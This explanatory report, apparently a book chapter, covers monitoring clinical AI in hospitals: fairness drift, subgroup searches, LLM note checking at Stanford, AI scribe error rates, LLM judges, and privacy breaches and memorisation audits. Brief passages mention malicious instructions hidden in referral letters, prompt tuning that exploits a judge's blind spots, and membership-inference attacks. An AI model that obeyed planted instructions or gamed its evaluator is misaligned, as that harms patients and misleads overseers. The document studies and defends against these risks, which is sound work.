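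Small samples can also make two groups appear to differ when they don't. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that if a team records only the size of each gap, not which group did better, random errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out. In the paper's example, the true rate is 50% in both groups, but samples of 500 and 2,000 produce an average measured gap of two points. With five events in one group and 50 in the other, and a true sensitivity of 70% in both, the average would be more than 17 points. Averaging many months of such gaps gives a steadier number that is still too high. Recording whether each gap is positive or negative avoids this problem.

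The same error can distort a comparison between an updated model and the original. In another of Ceross and Zhu's examples, updating widens the true gap by five points, but the audit shows an average increase of only three. They also simulated 2,000 audits of updated models, with 1,250 observations in each of ten periods. One standard method produced a conclusion in 81 audits, and three of those conclusions were wrong. With the same data, another method produced conclusions in 419 audits, but 43 were wrong, including 13 that reported a smaller gap when the gap had not shrunk by the required margin. A single audit after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update made a model fairer.

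Race data are often missing or too coarse. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because the other groups were too small. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* evaluates a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. It found a calibration gap of three percentage points among the 1,826 patients whose race was "Other or Unknown", who made up almost a fifth of the test data. A hospital can learn little from this result about who is affected. If staff later recorded race more completely, the patients in that category would change, and the gap could change too.

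Manufacturers may not provide a baseline for each patient group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices came with information on race or ethnicity. A hospital that buys a device without this information would need to measure its own baseline for each group.

Dividing patients by both race and sex makes the numbers even smaller. The Veterans Affairs data contain about 40,000 surgical cases per quarter. If race and sex were unrelated and everyone had the same risk, only about 17 Black women in the national system would develop pneumonia each quarter. Yet these combined groups can have the largest performance gaps. Roy and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray models in which minority patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group had the highest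 rates of missed disease, even when the overall AUROC exceeded 0.90.

Biased labels can hide a gap in performance between patient groups. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. It could predict cost accurately while underestimating how ill they were.

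A similar problem could affect sepsis labels that depend on doctors' decisions. Suppose two groups each have 100 septic patients, and the model flags 70 in each. Doctors recognise every case in the first group, so the measured sensitivity is 70%. In the second group they recognise only 80 cases, 65 of which the model flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 81%. The model appears to work better for the group that received worse care, although its true sensitivity is the same in both. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a team cannot detect such errors from observed data unless it knows how the bias arose.

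### Choosing groups in advance or searching for them

If a monitoring team chooses its groups and measures before it sees any results, it can't pick a favourable measure later. In the Veterans Affairs study, for example, somebody who wanted the pneumonia model to look fair to women could have reported its accuracy and left out its sensitivity. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that such design choices affect the results, and recommends documenting them along with the reasons.

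Choosing the groups and measures in advance also limits the number of chance findings. A team that checked eight groups on five measures every month would make 480 comparisons a year. At the usual 5% significance level, without correction for the number of tests, about 24 would appear to show a change even if nothing had changed.

*IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco, chooses which measures to monitor. A panel of clinicians, data scientists and others rates each proposed measure from 1 to 9, and keeps those that score at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. The panel considers equity alongside safety and effects on workflow. However, the feasibility score could lead the panel to drop measures for small groups, because their results are the hardest to measure.

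The published literature gives such panels limited help. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that many fairness measures lack clear definitions or clinical validation, and that researchers pay less attention to uncertainty and overlapping groups.

The main objection to a fixed list is that it may omit the affected patients because nobody thought to include them. Bissoto and colleagues tested a way to search for these patients, using 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart. A separate network, trained on ordinary photographs, converted each X-ray into a set of numbers. An algorithm then sorted the X-rays into 15 groups by those numbers and the model's predictions. Sorting the X-rays doesn't require labels, but measuring the model's performance within each group does.

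The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these 15 groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and type of image. Sensitivity was only 10% in a group with many heavy men. Analysis by recorded category did not reveal this problem, since sensitivity was 48% for men as a whole and 47% for severely obese patients.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the search found. Because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, it could put most of the flagged X-rays together. In one group, the model had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag) of 2%, as one would expect if it had flagged nearly everyone. That was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients.

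It was not clear why the model performed differently in some groups. Its sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between two groups with similar recorded characteristics. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending X-rays from groups in which the model performs poorly to a specialist, even if nobody knows what the patients have in common. This could protect patients until the cause is found, provided the hospital has enough specialists.

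Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search directly for groups in which a model's performance has fallen. The team first sets a minimum group size and the smallest fall that matters. The software uses part of the data to find a group that seems to have had such a fall, then tests the result on the remaining patients to guard against picking a group for which the model did badly only by chance.

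When Singh and colleagues applied a readmission model from an academic hospital at a hospital serving mostly disadvantaged patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of patients. A likely cause was the number of previous emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After correcting this input, the team no longer found a significant fall caused by differences in the inputs. The comparison was between hospitals, but a change in how one hospital extracts its data could have the same effect over time.

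Such searches need a lot of labelled data. In one simulation with 8,000 patients before the change and 8,000 after it, the method detected a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcome only 56% of the time. Dolin and colleagues still list identifying affected groups as an open problem. A hospital could reasonably monitor a short, fixed list of groups all year and run a wider search once a year, adding a newly found group to the list only if the gap also appears in later patients.

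## Systems that write text

The measures described so far compare each prediction with one right answer, such as sepsis or no sepsis. Hospitals now also use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, to draft notes, summarise charts and answer clinicians' questions. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) observe in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that there is no single correct paragraph to check such an answer against. Two good summaries of the same chart, for example, may share no sentences.

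Staff can also ask for almost anything. Stanford Health Care's ChatEHR gives a language model a patient's whole record and lets clinicians question it in a chat window. Stanford made ChatEHR available to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025, and by July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, sorted the first three months of requests into 849 kinds of medical task. Summaries were the most common but made up only 30% of requests. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine*, the team's article in *Nature Medicine*, concludes that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, are not enough to monitor how clinicians use such a system.

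The model can change too, because an outside company supplies it and decides when to update or retire it. In a 2025 talk, Stanford data scientist Timothy Keyes said the hospital could still use its usual framework of system integrity, performance and impact to monitor language models, but that performance was the hardest of the three to track.

### Recording when clinicians disagree

ChatEHR also runs seven automations, each of which applies a fixed prompt to many patients' records. Keyes describes one that looks for patients who might benefit from seeing a specialist. The model receives the referral criteria and the patient's notes, then writes a recommendation and a justification that cites the chart. A clinician reads both and decides whether to refer the patient. The hospital saves that decision in the record, and the team tracks how often clinicians disagree with the model's recommendation.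 A rising rate suggests that staff have started documenting care differently or that the prompt needs adjusting.

Each automation needs its own baseline. Shah and colleagues report that clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions for hospice care, but the target for the automation that screens for surgical infections is 10%. That target is lower because Stanford designed the automation to miss as few infections as possible.

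An agreement rate resembles a positive predictive value, since it covers only the patients the model picked out. The hospice automation screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients. To estimate its sensitivity, clinicians would also have to review a sample of the charts it passed over.

The chat window has no fixed recommendation to accept or reject, so users can mark an answer with a thumb up or down. About 5% of users do, and two thirds of their marks are positive. Among the five most common medical tasks, the positive share ranges from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for lists of barriers to discharge. With so few users responding, the positive share could change simply because different users start to respond.

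### Re-running tests when the supplier changes the model

Keyes's team keeps local benchmarks for important tasks. To build one for specialist referrals, the team shows clinicians the prompt and the notes for perhaps 100 patients and asks whether they would refer each one. The team can then run any new model on the same patients. Shah and colleagues re-run an automation's benchmark whenever a supplier updates or retires the model behind it, and use the results to choose a replacement.

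They also periodically re-extract some of the benchmark patients' records and compare the new extracts with the originals. If they differ, the fault may lie in the data feed rather than the language model.

A sample of a hundred patients is enough to reveal a serious failure but not a small one. Suppose the old version gets 80 cases right and the new one gets 85, correcting nine errors and making four new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would still happen about 27% of the time. The four new errors are still worth reading, since one of them may be dangerous.

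This routine depends on knowing when the model has changed. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, and found no version identifier for any of them. A hospital that buys such a product would have to re-run its tests on a schedule, or require the supplier to announce updates.

### Checking a note claim by claim

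No hospital can build a benchmark for every request, so Keyes's team also monitors known types of failure. Its main concern is claims about a patient that the chart does not support. The team estimates their rate by fact decomposition, in which software splits the text into individual claims and a language model checks each one against the chart. The rate is the number of unsupported claims divided by the total.

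Suppose a model writes: "The patient came in with chest pain that began two days ago. She takes 10 mg of amlodipine. Her ECG today was normal. She stopped smoking in 2019."

| Claim | What the chart contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She came in with chest pain | The same complaint in the triage note | Supported |
| The pain began two days ago | The same duration in the triage note | Supported |
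| She takes 10 mg of amlodipine | A prescription for 5 mg | Inaccuracy |
| Her ECG today was normal | An order for an ECG, but no result | Hallucination |
| She stopped smoking in 2019 | The same year in her history | Supported |

Two of the five claims are unsupported, a rate of 40%. Shah and colleagues call a claim an inaccuracy if it contradicts the chart and a hallucination if it has no basis in the chart. Five more claims, trivial but correct, would have lowered the rate to 20% with both errors still in the note, so the number of errors per note is worth reporting as well.

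The method misses some problems. If the chart also recorded an aspirin allergy and the note left it out, the score would not change. A claim copied from an outdated medicine list would count as supported. The check also would not reveal patient data leaking through the tool or malicious instructions hidden in a referral letter.

For chat summaries, Shah and colleagues use a variant that works on short passages. Their software cuts the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record closest in meaning, and Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether they support the claims in that piece. In 719 summaries from September to December 2025, this check found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

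Those figures depend on how reliable the checker is. If the search fails to retrieve the right passage, a true claim looks like a hallucination. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which the best version of an AI fact checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. At that rate, about two claims in a 30-claim summary would be in dispute, nearly as many as the 2.33 unsupported claims that Stanford found. The check is probably better for comparing models or months than for measuring the true error rate.

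In its report for August 2025, Stanford compared three of the models behind ChatEHR. GPT-4o mini, an ageing OpenAI model, made unsupported claims at a much higher rate than the other two, and the team recommended replacing it with a more reliable model. ChatEHR chooses a model according to the amount of text it has to process, so the three may have handled different kinds of request. Running the same requests through all three would have made the comparison fairer, but a large gap is still a good reason to drop a model that was due for replacement anyway.

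### Error rates of AI scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through their three scribes in mid-2026. Some were recordings with actors playing the patients, and others were scripts. Language models proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and a strict panel of other model runs tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, the panel failed to refute at least one error. A patient record might have prevented some of these errors, but the scribes had no access to one. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

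Many of the errors could affect care. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Other recent studies, which Fox and colleagues summarise, arrive at very different rates:

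| Who checked | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, on 356 of their own AI-drafted notes | Notes with an accidental omission | 18% |
| An automated reviewer, in a supplier's study | Notes with an error | 24.4% |
| Clinicians without assistance, in the same study | Notes with an error | 6.2% |
| Fifty doctors, on 12,999 sentences | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |

Reported hallucination rates vary partly because some are measured per sentence and others per note. If each note has 20 sentences and hallucinations occur independently, a rate of 1.47% per sentence means about 26% of notes contain at least one.

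The reviewer's instructions matter even more. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of their notes with the same model, it confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of these notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing its rate with a published one, but it can compare its rates from month to month if the instructions, the reviewing model and the unit stay the same.

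### Using one language model to judge another

A language model that grades another system's output against written criteria is called a judge. Its main advantage is that it saves clinicians time. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one supplier whose system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. At two minutes a note, reviewing them all would take clinicians over 33,000 hours a week. Clinicians can instead grade a modest number of notes, and the team can use their grades to calibrate a judge that grades thousands.

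LLM judges are poor at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the scribe audit, tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem.

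Methods detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If 15% of a hospital's notes had omissions, this method would flag about 55 of the 150 faulty notes in every 1,000, along with about 53 complete ones. That is much better than chance, but it misses most omissions.

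High agreement with clinicians can hide this kind of failure, just as high overall accuracy can when an outcome is rare. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge agrees with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones.

After deployment, both the judge and the system it grades can change. The supplier may update the model behind the judge, or the hospital may revise its criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded. If those scores move, the judge has changed, because the cases have not. But the fixed set can't show whether the judge still works on current patients, so clinicians must also review fresh notes. Together, the two checks help to locate a problem:

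| Scores on fixed cases | Scores on fresh notes | Clinicians' review of fresh notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | No change in quality | The judge changed |
| Stable | Worse | More errors | The system got worse, or the cases got harder |
| Stable | Stable | More errors | The judge misses a new kind of error |

The last row describes the most dangerous situation, which only the clinicians' review reveals. For example, a scribe might begin to leave out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the fixed cases include no such omission, the judge's scores on them will stay the same. The clinicians' sample should be random and include notes that the judge passed, because the judge can't refer errors it doesn't detect.

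If a team uses the judge to improve the system, trying many prompts and keeping the one with the highest score, it will tend to favour notes whose errors the judge fails to detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want independent assessors to compare the old and new versions on cases the team did not use to choose the prompt.

### Labels extracted from radiology reports

Language models can also turn radiologists' reports into labels for monitoring models that read scans. The American College of Radiology (ACR) does this in a registry called Assess-AI, which Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) describe in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*. Hospitals submit the imaging model's results and the matching reports, without patients' identities. A language model then answers a narrow question about each report, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain. The registry calculates how often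 the answer matches the imaging model's result and compares each hospital's rate with the rates at other hospitals. Local staff can open the mismatched cases to find the cause. If the rate drops after an upgrade, they can sort the results by scanner and software version.

ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls these labels "surrogate ground truth" because a language model infers them and no radiologist annotates them. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o extracted 98.6% of 61,488 labels correctly from reports on upper-limb X-rays, but at that accuracy 14 of 1,000 labels would still be wrong. If the imaging model made 40 other errors on those scans, about a quarter of the mismatches would come from extraction errors. A hospital should therefore read the mismatched cases before attributing them to the imaging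 model.

A label can be extracted correctly from a report and still be wrong about the image. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) distinguishes how accurately a label is extracted from whether the report is a suitable label for what the image shows. A radiologist looking for a fracture may not mention a slightly enlarged heart, and the extractor would then record that finding as absent. If the radiologist accepted the imaging model's mistake, the label would match the model's output and nobody would review the case. Local staff should therefore read a random sample of matching cases too.

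### What clinicians' agreement is worth

Stanford's monitoring relies heavily on clinicians' verdicts, with good reason. A clinician can weigh the importance of facts that a fact checker treats as equal, and may know things about the patient that are not in the chart. Clinicians also don't seem to share the judges' difficulty in spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught missing facts about as often as other errors.

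But Keyes also reports that clinicians are eager to read a language model's justification, and a fluent argument could persuade them of something false. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. In the scribe audit, two clinicians reviewed 46 possible errors and accepted 45 as genuine, including all 13 that the strict panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether nearly all the possible errors were real or whether clinicians tend to accept what they are asked to check.

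Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate. A rise in disagreement is still a useful warning, because clinicians have to notice something wrong to disagree. A fall, however, could mean either that the model has improved or that users have stopped checking. Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less as they get used to the text, and suggest tracking how often they open the source documents.

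In a stronger test, some clinicians would decide from the chart before seeing the recommendation. Suppose 81% of clinicians who see it first agree with it, but only 65% of those who decide first reach the same conclusion. That gap would suggest that the model is influencing many decisions. It might be misleading clinicians or pointing out evidence they would have missed. A second reviewer could examine the disputed cases to find out which.

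The clinicians who label Keyes's benchmark see only the prompt and the notes. Shah and colleagues also add verdicts from daily use to their benchmarks, and those come from clinicians who have read the model's argument. If some of these clinicians deferred to the model, its mistakes would be labelled as correct answers, and a better replacement would score lower for avoiding them. Marking which labels came from daily use would let the team score each new model with and without them.

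## Privacy breaches

A language model that summarises a patient's chart has to read it, and so does the software that checks the summary. Each new copy of the data creates another opportunity for a privacy breach, meaning access, use or disclosure that is not permitted.

A security incident threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. According to the trade site HIPAA Journal, security incidents and privacy breaches can each happen without the other. Ten thousand failed log-in attempts are a security incident even if no records get out. A breach doesn't require an attacker. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a Californian hospital group, reported that somebody accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform during an approved research study. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and details of orthopaedic care.

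US law distinguishes less sharply between privacy breaches and security incidents. The HIPAA security rule, eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), counts any unauthorised use or disclosure of information in a computer system as a security incident. A US hospital may therefore have to record an accidental upload as both.

### Routes and signals

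A deployed model can expose patients in at least five ways, each of which needs its own check.

| Route | Signal to watch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or software have too much access | Access logs showing who or what opened each record | Improper access that looks like normal work |
| Staff or software send patient data to a supplier | Outbound prompts, files and logs that contain names or record numbers | Uploads from personal devices, leaks at the supplier |
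| One patient's data appear in another's output | Identifiers in the output that don't match the open chart | Clinical details with no name or number attached |
| A tool records people without consent | Recordings with no matching consent or past their deletion date, complaints | Tools the hospital doesn't know about |
| Someone recovers training data from the model | Memorisation tests, unusual series of queries | Attacks on a copy of the model held elsewhere |

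The security rule requires hospitals to log activity in systems that hold patient data and to review the logs regularly, but doesn't specify how often. Long gaps between reviews can delay the discovery of a breach. Henry Ford Health's *HFH Media Notice* reports that the Michigan health system learned of suspicious activity in its record system on 10 October 2025. An employee had opened patients' records earlier that year without a work reason, and had printed or disclosed some of the information.

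Reviewers of access logs, like nurses who receive sepsis alerts, face many false positives. Suppose staff open 100,000 records a day, ten of them improperly. A rule that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 100 false positives a day, for a PPV of about 7%.

Software is easier to check because its normal behavior is narrower. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, needs data only on patients in two emergency departments, so a request from its account for anyone else's record should raise an alarm. A hospital may depend on others to notice such requests. UM Health-Sparrow's *Notice of Unauthorized Patient Data Access* (2026) describes outside companies that may have obtained information on about 186 patients through a national record exchange. Epic, which supplies the hospital's record system, reported the unusual activity to it.

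A hospital can act before a breach happens by blocking data on their way to a supplier. USA Health, a health system in Alabama, blocks what appears to be patient information from reaching public AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but only on machines it owns.

One patient's data could appear in another's output if the software attached the wrong chart to a prompt or mixed up two sessions. A scan can compare every name, birth date and record number in the output with the open chart, though it will also flag relatives and doctors. Stray clinical details are harder to recognise. If a summary included another patient's diabetes, Stanford's fact checker would class it as a hallucination, and the team might conclude that the model had invented it. Staff who review hallucinations should check whether each one matches another patient whose chart the system processed at about the same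 time.

Recordings raise questions of consent and retention. Sunnybrook, a Toronto hospital, keeps its AI scribe's recordings for 30 days, according to Policy Options (2026). Patients who consent also agree that their data can train the model, unless they opt out. A daily search for recordings older than 30 days would show whether deletion works, but it would not reveal copies held by a supplier. In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital let the supplier Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. No court has established this, but the allegation shows why a hospital should check complaints for signs of a privacy breach and not leave them to its lawyers.

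### What would have caught three breaches sooner

On 23 September 2024, the AI transcription tool Otter.ai recorded an online meeting at an Ontario hospital in which liver specialists discussed their patients. Captain Compliance's *The AI Scribe Breach That Exposed Patients* reports that the tool emailed a transcript and summary of the discussion, which covered seven inpatients, to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital reported the breach on 17 December, according to a letter from the province's privacy commissioner reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

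The transcription tool, Otter.ai, joined the meeting through the account of a doctor who had left the hospital in 2023. Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the doctor had used his personal email for work, so closing his hospital account did not remove him from the invitation list. More than a year after leaving, he installed Otter.ai and gave it access to his calendar. The tool can join scheduled meetings and share transcripts without being prompted.

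Checking invitation lists against current staff every month would have found the personal email address about a year before the recording. The law firm DWW likewise identifies the personal email and the standing invitation as the two critical gaps. During the call, a host who checked the participant list might have noticed the tool within minutes. A filter on outbound files would probably have missed the breach, because the conversation left the hospital through an ordinary video call. Monitoring only approved models would not have helped either, because the hospital had not adopted the tool.

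The second breach happened at Serviceaide, a supplier of AI software for managing IT requests. The company held a database of patient information from Catholic Health, a hospital network in western New York. Serviceaide stated in its notice that some of this information was publicly available from 19 September to 5 November 2024, and that it learned of this on 15 November. *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the breach affected 483,126 patients and that the exposed data included Social Security numbers, dates of birth and medical information.

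Catholic Health could not have seen this exposure in its own access logs. A daily attempt to open the database from outside, without a password, could have detected it by 20 September, eight weeks before Serviceaide found out. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but could not rule it out. Logs of every request to the database might have shown whether anyone had, so a hospital should require them in the contract.

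In the most recent of the three cases, an employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The breach affected 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The file may have included names, record numbers and medicines, and an internal review discovered the upload (*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients*, 2026). The hospital had the employee delete the conversation and asked the AI company to delete the data.

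The spreadsheet covered care up to September 2026 and the hospital began mailing letters on 22 October, so no more than about seven weeks passed between the upload and the letters. Notification was much faster than in the Serviceaide case. A filter like USA Health's could have blocked the upload if the employee was using a hospital computer. The internal review could only limit what happened afterwards, and a deletion request does not prove that the company kept no copy.

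### Notification deadlines

HIPAA's breach rule, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2009), presumes that any use or disclosure the law does not permit is a breach, unless the organisation shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The organisation must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data were, who received them, whether anyone acquired or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. At Bayview, names next to medicines would weigh heavily towards a breach, and confirmed deletion would weigh against one.

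The rule doesn't count some honest mistakes as reportable breaches, such as when a nurse opens the wrong chart in good faith while doing her job and doesn't go on to misuse or improperly share what she saw. The notification duties also don't apply to data that approved encryption has made unreadable to outsiders.

In the European Union, Articles 33 and 34 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set out the duties to give notice of personal data breaches. The GDPR's definition of a breach also covers the accidental loss or destruction of data, so a failure that permanently erased patients' records could count even if no unauthorised person saw them.

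| Who must hear | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery | Without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| Regulator | At the same time as patients if the breach affects 500 or more people; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the calendar year | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
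| News media | Within 60 days if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state | No general duty |
| Hospital, from its supplier | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery | Without undue delay |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting a breach to regulators from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so hospitals should check the current rules.

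HIPAA's 60-day limit for notification runs from the first day the organisation knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A hospital that collects access logs but never reads them could therefore miss the deadline without knowing that it applied. Loma Linda's accidental upload happened on 25 May 2026, and the organisation posted its notice 63 days later, on 27 July. The notice's reference number begins with 260528. If that means staff logged the incident on 28 May, the notice appeared 60 days after they did so.

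A supplier can add another 60 days before patients must be told. Serviceaide learned of its data exposure on 15 November 2024, so it had until 14 January 2025 to tell Catholic Health. If Catholic Health learned only then, its deadline for telling patients was 15 March. If Serviceaide legally counted as Catholic Health's agent, both deadlines fell on 14 January. Serviceaide dated its notice 5 May and reported the breach to the US health department on 9 May, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

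Those dates look late even on the more generous reading, unless law enforcement had asked for a delay or the breach legally counted as discovered later. Serviceaide said it needed a "time-intensive review" to identify the patients. But the rule allows for incomplete information. Hospitals can notify patients in several mailings, and suppliers can send further details as they become available. A hospital could avoid most of this delay with a contract that requires the supplier to report breaches within a few days.

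### What a model retains about its training patients

A model memorises when it retains details of individual patients rather than general patterns. Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In a simple version, the attacker gives the model the person's record and measures how well it predicts each event from the ones before. Models tend to make better predictions on records they were trained on, so unusually accurate predictions suggest that the person's record was in the training data. The attacker needs to have part of the record already, but membership can reveal something new, such as an HIV diagnosis if the hospital trained the model only on patients of an HIV clinic.

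The risk of a privacy breach depends on the model's output. COMPOSER returns a risk score, which reveals little to an attacker. Some newer models learn to continue a patient's history, event by event, and could in principle reproduce part of a real record.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a healthcare foundation model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified hospital records. They gave the model either a patient's demographic details or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record, after removing any code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis. They then generated many possible continuations and counted a diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of them.

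| Diagnosis | AUROC from demographics | AUROC from 50 codes | Patients predicted positive from 50 codes | Share of those who had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% |

Demographic details alone produced no positive predictions. The better results with 50 codes do not prove memorisation, because a doctor who knew more of the history would also guess better. One patient's record included a very low count of certain immune cells, which makes a prediction of HIV reasonable. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a brief emergency visit. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, although nothing obvious in the prompt suggested it.

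In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) distinguished memorisation from good prediction by comparing a model's performance on patients in its training data with its performance on other patients. They trained the model on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and had it reconstruct 100 tokens (the small units into which the software divides a record) for 3,000 patients from each group. With long prompts, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on the training patients.

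They then chose 600 patients with depression, 300 from the training data and 300 the model had not seen. Each prompt was the shortest opening of the patient's record that no other training patient shared, and the model continued it 20 times. At the stage of training when the model predicted new data best, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the unseen patients, compared with 11.0% for training patients without the diagnosis. An attacker who saw depression in one continuation could therefore raise the estimated chance that the patient had it only from about 12%, the rate among all patients, to about 17%.

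The most sensitive test used canaries, which are invented items that testers put into training data and later try to recover. Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Because the label was unrelated to the patient's health, the model could recover it only by memorizing the record. The AUROC for predicting the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500, equivalent to chance, for unseen ones. A third model, which the team deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, recovered the labels almost perfectly.

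These results suggest that memorisation was weak across a large group of patients and that these attacks offer no practical way to extract one patient's private information. Stronger attacks might still succeed, and an average can hide a few patients whose records the model memorised well. The short prompts may also have missed memorised diagnoses that came much later in the record. The overtrained model suggests a risk for hospitals that retrain on a small local group of patients. These hospitals should repeat the tests before releasing each new version, then monitor query logs for accounts that submit many slightly altered partial histories.

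### Patient data in the monitoring system

Monitoring also creates stores of patient data. Checking for fairness drift requires each patient's sex and race alongside the prediction and the outcome, and checking AI-drafted notes requires the notes and often the conversation they summarise. Someone who broke into the monitoring database might find sensitive records that are better organised than those in the original system.

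Public dashboards can expose records that their charts do not show. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2026) reports that Abigail Haddad, an independent data scientist, found nearly 50 US government dashboards, built with Microsoft's Power BI, that had apparently sensitive column names and let technically skilled visitors request the underlying data. Federal agencies took down one dashboard, for a programme that treats people with illnesses linked to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and confirmed that personal information may have been accessible. They found no evidence of misuse.

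Microsoft calls this access a feature and holds the data's owner responsible for what the data contains. Haddad considers it a design problem because so many agencies made the same mistake. Haddad has the better argument about the cause, but a hospital can't wait for a redesign. The hospital can build its monitoring dashboard on a separate table that contains only totals, then test from outside what the dashboard returns.

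Many of the checks can use totals instead of individual records, which is called aggregation. For example, a team can calculate the population stability index from the number of patients in each band, without keeping individual records. But totals can still identify people. If a dashboard reports 15 patients with sepsis, 12 of them men, and hides the figure for women because it is small, anyone can subtract to find that there were three. Hiding more figures would prevent this but would also conceal the small groups in which fairness gaps are hardest to detect.

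Minimisation means collecting only what a measure requires. Calculating AUROC requires scores and labels but no names, and an age band can often replace a date of birth. Chart reviewers need to find the patient's record, so the team can use random codes and store the key separately. Minimisation limits the damage if other protections fail. Loma Linda's file held no Social Security numbers, financial information or complete treatment records, whereas Serviceaide's database exposed far more about each person. But the team can't later investigate questions it didn't foresee, such as a gap between groups it never recorded.

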